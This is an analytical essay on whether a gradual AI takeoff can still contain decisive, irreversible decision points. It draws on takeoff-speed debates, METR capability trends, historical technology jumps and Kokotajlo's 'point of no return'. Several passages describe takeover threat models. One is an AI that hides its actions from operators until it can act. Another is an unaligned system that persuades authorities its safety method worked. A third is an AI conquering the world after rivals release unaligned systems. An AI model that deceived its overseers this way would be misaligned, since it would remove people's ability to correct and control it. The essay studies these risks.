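# Decisive decision points in a gradual AI takeoff

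## What a gradual AI takeoff is

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from having a modest influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Most writers describe it as ending in superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. They most often expect this to happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a blog article about a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, illustrates this with a programming assistant that does 1 percent of the work of building a new AI. A better assistant might do 5 percent, and a later one 50 percent. A system that can do anything a person can do could do all of the work, faster than people and in millions of copies, and its successors would then arrive even sooner.

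Many accounts of AI takeoff focus on one moment when somebody settles humanity's future, for instance by switching on a system or declining to stop a project. Such a moment is a decision point, a limited period in which identifiable people choose between options with lastingly different outcomes. These accounts often place it right beside a sudden leap in AI capabilities. Whether a takeoff without that leap still has decision points depends first on what "gradual" means, and people have used the word in several ways.

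### Duration and output

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classed takeoffs by how long they last. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) summarises his categories as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). A takeoff's length is hard to measure because "modest" and "overwhelming", the terms that mark its start and end, have no agreed thresholds.

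In 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on making AI systems do what people intend, proposed a test that avoids the problem by looking at the world economy. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. World output now grows at around 3 percent a year, which doubles it in a little over two decades. Even a slow takeoff, by this test, therefore includes at least four years of growth at several times the present rate before the first one-year doubling. In this later usage, a slow takeoff lasts years or longer, so weaker AI changes the world before the strongest AI exists. This includes much of what Bostrom called a moderate takeoff.

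AI Impacts applied a general version of the test to economic history, looking for times when world output doubled in n years without first having doubled in 4n years or less. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The estimates for those millennia are sparse. The industrial revolution was not one of the cases, so a fast takeoff in this sense would be the first in five thousand years.

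Output is an awkward measure of AI progress, though. The post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could improve steadily for years while remaining a tiny share of the economy, and noticeably affect output only when it was nearly able to transform everything. Suppose AI labour substitutes perfectly for human labour, so that total output is 1 + A, where 1 is the human part (held constant) and A is the AI part, which multiplies by k every year. Output doubles over the coming year once 1 + kA = 2(1 + A), or A = 1/(k − 2). If AI output triples each year, this happens when A reaches 1. Four years earlier A was 1/81, so total output has almost doubled, from about 1.01 to 2, and a little ordinary growth in the human part is enough to pass Christiano's test. If AI output grows tenfold each year, the one-year doubling begins when A is only 1/8, and total output has grown by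 only about 12 percent over the previous four years. AI output grows smoothly in both cases, but the first takeoff is on the border of slow and the second is clearly fast.

The tripling case comes from a reply to that post, apparently written by Christiano, judging by its wording. The reply raises the chance of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent, with most of the probability close to the border. It also lists factors that the simple calculation leaves out. Takeoff is slowed because humans and AI systems are partly complements, each making the other more productive, and because new computers take time to build. But AI companies may speed takeoff up by putting most of their AI labour into AI research, where it accelerates progress long before it adds much to measured output.

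### The disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI could destroy humanity, rejects the view of takeoff behind the test. In his main scenario, the economy keeps growing at about its usual rate until everyone suddenly dies. There is no period of 19 percent growth beforehand because regulation and habit keep earlier AI systems out of much of the economy, and those systems lack whatever makes the final, dangerous one so much more capable.

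Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff is that a very powerful AI will come before an incredibly powerful one, and that companies will already be using the weaker system because they invest in whatever is useful. Yudkowsky agrees that there will be precursors, but denies that a system with 95 percent of the technology must have anything like 95 percent, or even 10 percent, of the effect. Chimpanzees, for example, share most of the human brain's design but haven't built even part of a spacecraft. Some effects also depend on thresholds. An AI that could hide nearly all of its actions from its operators would have reason to wait and behave well, while a slightly more capable one that could hide all of them might act.

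Christiano responds to the chimpanzee comparison by arguing that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build spacecraft, so that ability could appear abruptly as a by-product, whereas engineers aim at usefulness directly and will tend to get it bit by bit. Yudkowsky replies that this explains why the history might not repeat itself but doesn't show that it won't. They disagree mainly about how technical progress turns into practical effect. Observation settles this only slowly, because Yudkowsky expects the economy to grow at its normal rate right up to the end. Their views are closer than the labels suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano, the leading defender of gradual takeoff, still gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

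### Speed and smoothness

Using "slow" and "gradual" interchangeably causes some of the confusion. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* separates speed (slow or fast) from continuity (continuous or discontinuous). A continuous takeoff has no large jumps above the earlier trend, whatever its speed. A discontinuity is a jump in a measured capability that equals many years of progress at the earlier rate.

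The two properties can come in any combination. A capability that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year without leaving its trend line, so a takeoff could be continuous and still finish within a year. A takeoff could also be slow but discontinuous, if a laboratory discovered a method worth ten years of ordinary progress and factories, hospitals and ministries then took two decades to adopt it. Astral Codex Ten compares Davidson's forecast to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but steep. Davidson expected about three years between AI that could do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year.

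### Where measured progress stands

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, maintains the most cited measure in this debate, the "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. On a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

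Growth has steepened. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days over the longer record, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and remarked that none of this growth had involved very large jumps. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. At that pace, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at 210 days, so one year covers what would have taken nearly two at the old pace. That is a large acceleration, but it is spread over the year and across successive models, with no overnight jump equal to ten years of progress.

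The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles by merging many benchmarks into one scale, allows the same check on a single release. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on November 9, 2026, five points above the previous best and higher than the earlier trend predicted. In September, Epoch had estimated that trend at about 14 points a year, so five points represents about four months of progress. A discontinuity as defined above would need a jump many times that size, and Bogaart and colleagues call the score just one data point.

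The doubling time of these curves is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human completion times through METR's analysis and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal steps on the chart are also not equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizons can therefore grow faster for a time even if AI systems are not improving faster.

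Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has a unit that always means the same amount of "better", so whether a model was a leap or a small step depends on the measure. Converting a jump into years of earlier progress only partly answers this objection, because it requires extending the earlier trend, and a trend that is straight on one scale can be curved on another. It makes sense to reserve the word "discontinuity" for steps so large that they would show on any reasonable scale, and the recent record on these two measures has none.

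The curves also describe some kinds of work much better than others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three metrics, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, and on these METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that extrapolated METR horizons at 80 percent success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long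 as Google's. If Naam is right, the takeoff is still continuous but at an earlier stage than it appears from the headline numbers.

### Acceleration and forecasts

The most important measure for recursive self-improvement is how much AI is already speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its central estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably accounts for most of the difference. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the published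 chart and suspected a substantial one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a slope about 1.6 times the earlier one.

METR's estimate led the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, to shorten its timelines considerably. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) put the median date for an AI that could replace a company's human software engineers at mid-2028. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a stronger milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, would likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company with such AI researchers would rather dismiss all its human researchers than go without them. The update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The group's methods produced medians ranging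 from February 2027, in its full model fitted to METR's estimate, to mid-2028, in one simple extrapolation. Even the most aggressive version of its August forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance to the speed-up it now infers. The group had underestimated how sharply progress would accelerate, but the acceleration was not a break in the trend.

If these dates are right, a takeoff could count as fast by Christiano's output test even if AI capabilities improved without a sudden jump. If AI could do all white-collar work by 2028 and world output doubled within a year soon afterwards, no four-year doubling could have come first, because that requires growth of about 19 percent a year and growth has stayed far below that.

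Other forecasters expect much later dates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates. Yet the large expert survey they cite had a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Different definitions explain part of the spread, but people with similar training also disagree when they look at the same data. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to stop planning around a single date and to build monitoring that can detect abrupt changes as well as extend trends, because forecasters have almost no resolved predictions by which to judge their accuracy.

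Even if the trends hold and no discontinuity comes, there may still be decisive moments. Gradual progress would rule them out only if small changes in what AI can do always left people able to take back their earlier choices, and no capability curve can show that. The argument against decisive moments is that each generation of AI would resemble the one before it, people would meet every problem first in a milder form, and a company or government that chose badly one year could choose better the next. Christiano has also described ways of losing control of the future in which no single moment matters.

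## Why a jump in capability differs from an irreversible choice

Some researchers think that a decisive moment requires a sudden leap in capability. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* lists two outcomes that arguably require a large discontinuity: a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for one party to dominate all others, and a single important "deployment" event, in which somebody puts a system to use and the world changes as a result. The piece also explains why ordinary releases seldom have such effects. A new audio player, for example, can spread to millions of machines very quickly, but it replaces players that were only slightly worse. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, also for AI Impacts, Katja Grace (2018) thought that somebody could take over the world without a step change in anything, but that this was less likely.

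The audio player argument is about better products replacing worse ones. People also sign treaties and give away secrets, and whether they can undo those acts has little to do with how fast capabilities improve. Discontinuity, irreversibility, pivotality and choice therefore need separate definitions.

### Definitions

A discontinuity, defined earlier as a jump of many years' progress, can occur in a capability curve without anyone making a consequential decision.

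Irreversibility is a matter of degree. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, suggests treating it as "a continuum, not a dichotomy" and asking what it would cost to undo the change. People can replant many forests at some expense, but they can't bring back anyone who died of air pollution. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, apply the same idea to AI, calling a decision irreversible if the expected cost of reversing it is large, counting physical, strategic, legal, financial and political costs. Their examples include the use of force and the release of software that spreads by itself.

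Whether a choice is irreversible depends on time as well as cost. *AR6 SYR Annex I*, the glossary of the United Nations' climate science panel (the IPCC), defines a system's disturbed state as irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than that. So a choice is irreversible over a stated period if undoing its effects within that period is impossible or would cost more than anyone able to do it is willing to pay. A company can withdraw a chatbot in an afternoon, but once it has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot recall the copies.

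Whether an act is irreversible also depends on how one describes it. Sunstein points out that every act is irreversible under a narrow enough description, because time runs one way. A couple who spent July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. The definition is only useful for broad conditions that somebody might want to restore, such as a living forest or a government's ability to stop an AI project. Vagueness about this is common in other fields too. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* found that, of the scientific articles it analysed that make substantive use of these words, 74.7 percent never define them.

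Pivotality is how much the outcome differs between the options. If people would have an 80 percent chance of keeping lasting control over AI under one option and a 50 percent chance under another, the pivotality of that choice for lasting human control is 30 percentage points. The calculation has to include how everyone else would respond. For example, a laboratory that cancels a dangerous project has changed little if a rival finishes the same project a month later.

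A choice exists when identifiable people have a limited time to choose between at least two options they could really take. They don't have to know how much depends on the choice. A decision point, as the previous section defined it, requires a choice, high pivotality and high irreversibility, but not a discontinuity.

The table gives one case for each combination of a jump and an irreversible choice.

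| | Easily reversed or abandoned | Irreversible choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Jump in capability** | The steamship *Great Eastern*, about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size; its owners sold it and other builders carried on with smaller ships | The atomic bomb, about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosives; the United States dropped two on Japanese cities |
| **No jump** | Chess programs from 1984 to 2018, which improved steadily; a player who disliked one could go back to another | Clear-cutting an ancient redwood forest with ordinary logging equipment |

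The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, found little reason for building it except that the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought it was a good idea. Its holds were never full, it lost money for years, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years. Its investors could not recover their losses, but world shipping went on much as before.

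With the atomic bomb, the jump in capability and the choice to use it came close together but were separate. American scientists tested the first bomb in July 1945, and the government used two in August. The government already had the weapon when it made that choice, and it could have chosen differently. An irreversible choice can also occur without a jump in capability, as when loggers destroy a redwood forest with existing technology. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used the redwood example in a 1974 article, which Sunstein discusses, to argue that keeping an option open has a value of its own when better information may arrive later.

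### How often technologies have jumped

The estimates for the ship and the bomb come from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated until 2020), which examined how common large jumps are in technology generally, as a starting point for estimating how likely one is in AI. AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, then looked for historical data on the more promising ones. The resulting dataset covered 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the price of books.

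For each new record in a trend, they worked out how long the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate and subtracted the time that had actually passed:

jump in years = (new level − previous level) ÷ earlier yearly progress − years elapsed

Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 units a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and now stands at 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump equals 95 years of progress at the old rate. For exponential trends, the same calculation uses growth rates. The study called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a jump of more than 100 years large. Because many historical records are patchy, a researcher also called a jump "robust" if they judged it a clear break from a well-established trend.

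Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a hundred years or more. The researchers counted 88 jumps, 39 of them large, from 63 events. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. Besides the *Great Eastern* and the atomic bomb, these include the pyramid of Djoser, the first two telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the first intercontinental missile.

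These results depend on how one draws the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing along an even steeper curve, and if all ships followed that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

Some of the largest jumps came from smooth progress that reached a practical threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but they could not set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly some 1,600 miles without landing. The first plane to do this, in 1919, crossed about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner. Grace argues that people watching the rocket trends could have predicted the missile jump in the same way, because an unpowered missile must be moving very fast to cross an ocean.

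A jump can also fail to last. The telegraph cable of 1858 cut the time to send a short message across the Atlantic from over a week to less than a day, a jump equal to 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate. It worked for about a month, and the next working cable came eight years later. Grace suspects that the persistence of one businessman, Cyrus Field, changed the date of lasting transatlantic communication by years, although it hardly affected the size of either jump. If so, Field's decisions were somewhat pivotal in a way that the size of the jumps does not measure.

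### What the historical record says about AI

About 32 percent of the trends AI Impacts studied had a large, robust jump, but it chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so this figure is a loose upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate check of 50 technologies, judged that 12 had seen a big discontinuity and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That gives 4 in 50, or 8 percent, which its author thought might still be too high.

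The base rate of jumps depends heavily on whether one counts by time or by progress. An average trend had a large, robust jump about once in a thousand years, which suggests roughly a 1 percent chance in any decade. But those jumps supplied about 14 percent of the progress in an average trend. A takeoff would involve an enormous amount of progress in a few years, so the yearly rate probably understates the chance of a jump. The 14 percent figure seems a better guide, though it comes from a mixed set of trends that were deliberately selected for jumps.

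Only two of the 38 trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump equal to ten years of progress. Chess programs improved so evenly that a 2008 point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the program that transformed image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in a contest with two earlier years of results.

Measuring a jump by how many years of progress it equals is also a very strict test when the trend is fast. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, three years of progress would be ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase. If the next model went from 27-hour tasks to 27,000-hour tasks, which would take one person more than a decade of full-time work, the jump would equal only about three years of progress, well short of the ten that AI Impacts calls moderate. A company could therefore surprise the world without producing a discontinuity by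 this standard, so the absence of one is less reassuring than it sounds.

AI Impacts concluded that none of the arguments it had seen gave good reason to think a large jump was more likely in AI than the low rate for all technologies would suggest, but it considered the question open. It also said that AI systems improving AI systems would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last, though the result might look much like one to people living through it. Of the 38 historical trends it studied, 15 had a fairly sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace had not checked this pattern carefully, but if it holds, a jump is often the beginning of a faster trend.

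The size of a jump is a poor guide to its importance. Penicillin did not cause a jump equal to ten years of earlier progress in American syphilis cases or deaths, partly because treatment was already improving fast. Trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while all other trends averaged 0.7. Grace found no jumps in the three measures closest to overall value, although these were also among the hardest to track. Grace did not examine which events followed from a choice that people could have reversed, so the study can inform estimates of whether AI capability will jump, but not of whether the takeoff will contain decision points.

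### How a smooth cause can have an abrupt, lasting effect

The transatlantic flight shows smooth progress causing a sudden change. A simple equation shows how such a change can also be hard to undo:

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Here x is the state of some system, r is an outside condition that changes slowly, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The system rests where dx/dt is zero, which happens when r = x³ − x. When r is 0, the system can rest at x = −1 or x = 1, and it returns to either state after a small disturbance. It can also rest at x = 0, but the slightest push sends it away to one side or the other.

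Suppose the system starts at −1 and r slowly rises. The low resting state moves up a little and the balance point moves down towards it, until the two meet at x = −1/√3, or about −0.58. This happens when r = 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. Above that value the low state no longer exists, and x moves up to the only resting state left, at 2/√3, or about 1.15. If r is then lowered, x stays in the high state until r falls below −0.385, where that state disappears.

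| r | Resting value of x as r rises | Resting value of x as r falls |
|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | −1.16 | −1.16 |
| −0.38 | −1.15 | 0.63 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 1.15 |
| 0.40 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

When r is between −0.385 and 0.385, the state of the system depends on its history as well as on r, which is called hysteresis. Suppose a committee raises r by 0.01 each year. The step from 0.38 to 0.39 is the same size as all the others. At 0.38 the system stays where it is, but if the committee raises r to 0.39 and leaves it there, the system moves to a different state, and the committee can bring it back only by cutting r by more than 0.77.

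Climate scientists use this equation to study parts of the Earth that may have thresholds. *Tipping in an adaptive climate network model* (Bdolach, Kurths and Yanchuk, 2025) applies it to ice sheets, ocean currents and the Amazon rainforest, with global temperature as r. *Dynamics of Tipping Cascades on Complex Networks* (Krönke, Wunderling and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of it as a minimal model of ecosystems with two stable states. *Emergence of cascading dynamics in interacting tipping elements of ecology and climate* (2019) lists the density of algae in shallow lakes among the things that behave roughly this way.

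The point of no return comes some time after r crosses the threshold, because x moves very slowly at first. If r steps from 0.38 to 0.39, x takes about 16 units of time to move from −0.63 to −0.52. If r goes back to 0.38 before then, x returns to the low state. After that, x continues to the high state even if r goes back. *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds (2017)* gives the general rule that if a brief crossing lasts twice as long, r must exceed the threshold by only about a quarter as much for the system to recover.

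*Slow Passage through a Saddle-Node Bifurcation in Discrete Dynamical Systems (2023)* explains that when a condition like r rises steadily, the system's response lags by an amount proportional to the two-thirds power of the speed of the rise. If r rises eight times as fast, it gets about four times as far past the threshold before x shifts, which leaves half as long to turn back. *Tipping points in open systems (2011)* describes systems that have a safe state at every level of the outside condition. The safe state moves as the condition changes, and above a critical speed the system can't keep up with it. A continuous change can therefore do lasting damage if it is too fast.

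The equation illustrates a possibility and does not model AI. Nobody has shown that human control over AI, or society's dependence on it, follows a curve of this shape, and the numbers 0.385 and 1.15 don't correspond to anything in any AI forecast. Many systems have no such threshold and return to their earlier state when the cause goes away. The equation is still a counterexample to the claim that a smooth cause must have a smooth or easily reversible effect.

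### Hard cases

As the Greenland ice sheet melts, its surface sinks into lower and warmer air, which melts it faster. According to Bdolach and colleagues, this loss would start to sustain itself at somewhere between 0.8 and 3.0 °C of warming above pre-industrial levels, and complete melting would raise the sea by about seven metres. Numerous studies suggest that the ice sheet is close to this threshold or may already have reached it. The change would be vast and, on any human time scale, irreversible. But crossing the threshold is not a decision point by the definitions above, because it would result from the emissions of billions of people over two centuries, none of whom chose it and hardly any of whom could have changed the outcome alone. A decision point would exist if some group, such as the governments of the largest emitters, could still keep the ice sheet below its threshold and had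 a limited time to agree to do so.

Marriage is a momentous choice that a couple may be able to reverse. Sunstein observes that if divorce is difficult, people have reason to do far more to keep their options open before they marry. How irreversible a wedding is therefore depends on the law. If a couple can easily divorce a year later, the wedding is not a decision point in the strict sense, however important it feels. But a reversible choice may still have permanent effects. For example, a government might halt all large AI training runs and be able to lift the halt after twelve months. If a foreign rival used those months to take a lead that nobody could later close, lifting the halt would not undo that effect.

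Sunstein's example of an irreversible choice that makes little difference is the loss of a wisdom tooth. The tooth won't grow back, and hardly anyone's life is different without it. Similarly, an AI company that publishes a dangerous technique can never make it secret again. But if three competitors were going to publish the same technique within the week, withholding it would have delayed its release by only a few days.

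## The point of no return

An AI company might achieve a lot by keeping a dangerous technique secret while nobody else is working on the problem, but that chance runs out as competitors catch up. A group's point of no return is the time after which the group, with given means, can no longer much change an outcome. This point can come long before the outcome, and it can pass without anyone making a choice at that moment.

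Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, applied this idea to AI in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020). People who expect an AI takeover soon reasonably tend to avoid plans that take many years to pay off, but Kokotajlo thinks they often count the years to the wrong date, the day when AI systems are firmly in political control and hold a monopoly on violence. The date that matters for planning is when people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. If AI systems would take control in 2040 but nobody could prevent it after 2032, a plan that pays off in 2035 is three years too late.

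Kokotajlo credits the philosopher Toby Ord with essentially the same point about catastrophes in general. Ord recommends concentrating on "the time of action" and gives climate change as an example, because its effects are so delayed. If the Greenland ice sheet crossed its threshold this decade, most of the resulting sea level rise would still be far in the future, but it would be too late to prevent it cheaply.

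### Three ways to lose influence early

Kokotajlo gives three examples of situations in which it is already too late although no AI system holds political power.

In one scenario, a laboratory has an AI system that is smarter than people and pursues goals of its own accord, and the laboratory is still keeping it isolated from the outside world. Nobody knows how to align such a system, that is, how to make it pursue the goals people intend. Rivals will soon have their own version, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger, so they will release an unaligned system. Only another unaligned system could oppose it. Kokotajlo considers the outcome settled at that point, even if the AI needs years to conquer the world.

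This example requires very advanced AI, but developers could reach it along a smooth trend. The closeness of the rivals fits gradual progress rather well. If one laboratory had made a large leap that others couldn't copy, it would have more time to persuade them or to work on alignment. A leap that everyone could copy would be worse, because it would leave less time for warnings. Each rival could still decline to release its system, so the point of no return has passed for the worried laboratory and its allies but not for everyone.

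In Kokotajlo's second example, many weak and narrow AI systems have spread through the economy and are beginning to drive a slow takeoff. Their capabilities improve much faster than the methods for keeping them safe. They also make so much money that political opposition to slowing them down or keeping them out of positions of power is too strong to overcome. People concerned about the risk wish they had done more research earlier, or built a political movement when the opposition was weaker.

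This could happen without any jump in capability, because the gradual growth of profits causes the damage. It is less clear that this is a point of no return, because political will can come back. A serious accident or a stock market crash could turn voters and legislators against an industry that had seemed untouchable. The political obstacle has to last until a physical or military change makes it permanent, and Kokotajlo doesn't explain in his short sketch why it would.

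In the remaining example, AI is not yet very capable except at persuasion. Powerful ideological factions have better persuasion tools than the people worried about AI because they have more money and data. Public debate has become so tribal that governments and AI projects won't listen to any argument about AI risk. Alternatively, the community worried about AI falls apart or gets worse at working out what is true.

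A sudden leap in AI's persuasive ability would damage public reasoning faster, but propaganda that becomes a little cheaper and more effective each year could eventually do the same damage. This is the most speculative of the examples. Print, radio and television all changed how propaganda worked, and societies have sometimes recovered from periods of very bad public reasoning. The damage from AI tools would be a point of no return only if it lasted longer than the time left for dealing with more capable AI.

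### Why world output is a poor signal

Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), argues that world output is only loosely connected to the point of no return. If people can lose their influence before AI holds power, they would want a measure they could use as an early warning, and world output is an obvious candidate because Christiano's test for a slow takeoff already uses it.

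The argument starts from the observation that faster growth and a point of no return would both be effects of AI capabilities, though perhaps of different ones. Each effect would also follow its cause after some delay:

date of faster growth = date when AI gains the economically important abilities + time for them to spread

date of the point of no return = date when AI gains the dangerous abilities + time for them to take effect

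The point of no return and the speedup in economic growth each come when the relevant abilities have arrived and had time to take effect, so the two dates will be close only if those sums of arrival date and delay happen to be close. Suppose AI gains the economically important abilities in 2030 and businesses need five years to put them to use, so growth speeds up in 2035. If the dangerous abilities arrive in 2032 and take effect within a year, the point of no return comes in 2033, two years before growth speeds up, even though the economically important abilities arrived first.

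Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the dangerous abilities could take effect before AI speeds up the world economy. Faster growth requires designing and testing new products, building factories and competing with established firms. A political or military takeover can be much quicker; Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI system also has to be cheaper than human workers to replace them across the economy, but a political faction might gladly pay a million dollars a day for a single brilliant strategist. And an unaligned system might not need to seize anything. If the method meant to make it safe had failed, it would only have to help convince the authorities that the method had worked, and many respected people would probably be saying so already.

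Economic growth could also stay normal because nobody sells the technology. In a cold war between superpowers, governments might keep most of the best AI research to themselves, so the strategic balance could change completely while the economy grew at its usual rate.

The point of no return can also come early in a slow takeoff. Kokotajlo imagines a government that requisitions the country's large computing centres and builds a human-level system that costs $10,000 for each hour of its own thinking. The system is clever enough to neutralise its opponents but too expensive to do many people's jobs. Its costs fall slowly and restrictions limit its use, so world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, but the point of no return came soon after the system was built, long before most people felt any economic effect.

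European expansion is a historical comparison. In Kokotajlo's view, people outside Europe had largely lost the ability to prevent European dominance by 1700, though the outcome had still been open in 1000. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the world's oceans. World output was apparently still on about the trend it had followed since antiquity. The industrial revolution began around 1760, and growth in world output really picked up around 1850.

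The comparison is suggestive, but it depends partly on the choice of statistic. Growth in Britain sped up well before 1700, so somebody watching the leading economies would have been warned earlier than somebody watching the world total. Kokotajlo also advises against relying heavily on such analogies.

One objection is that AI can be economically useful in far more ways than it can be catastrophic, so some extra growth should come first. Kokotajlo answers that a noticeable acceleration would require automating an unusually large share of human work, perhaps 30 percent, and that those tasks could easily include enough to cause a point of no return. The 30 percent figure is illustrative, so the disagreement is about which tasks AI masters first. Kokotajlo agrees that the market value of leading AI companies would be a much better signal than economic output, since investors try to price in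 what AI will do later.

There is good reason to treat ordinary growth figures as weak evidence that there is still time to act, even though the point of no return may not come before growth speeds up. Kokotajlo says it could also come at the same time or years afterwards.

Kokotajlo would prefer to judge a takeoff by the conditions before the first potential point of no return. A takeoff is slower, in this sense, if people have smaller failures to learn from, if the important AI systems differ from one another, if several projects share the lead, and if many more people take the risk seriously. The definition also counts how strange and fast-changing the world has become by then. These conditions are much harder to measure than output, and some could hold without the others. But unlike a growth rate, they describe whether people would have a chance to correct their mistakes.

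### Forecasting the date

Kokotajlo has also put a rough date on the point of no return. In November 2021, the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky published *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, an article on forecasts based on comparisons between AI models and the human brain. Karnofsky thought AI able to transform the world by 2036 was plausible but not the best default expectation. Kokotajlo replied in the comments that he would be mildly surprised if AI had *not* caused a point of no return by then, and that transformative AI would follow within five years.

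The reasoning was that there are many routes to a point of no return and any one of them is enough. With five independent routes, each with a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. But the routes are probably not independent, because most of them become more likely if AI progress is fast and less likely if it stalls. If either all of them occurred or none did, the chance would be only 10 percent.

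Karnofsky objected that someone could also have listed many possible routes in 1970 or 1990, when a similar forecast would have been wrong. Kokotajlo thought the situation had changed because several methods now seemed within reach, whereas earlier there had been only the hope of an unprecedented breakthrough, but he conceded that he might have been just as excited in 2006. Karnofsky also pointed out that GPT-3, a large language model released in 2020, had been available for over a year and nobody had got it to do economically relevant work much as a person would. That objection is weaker now that public models complete some software tasks that take skilled people more than a day. However, the length of the tasks models can complete doesn't measure how much influence anyone has left, and the two forecasters never settled how they would recognise that a point of no return had passed.

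### The objection about interventions

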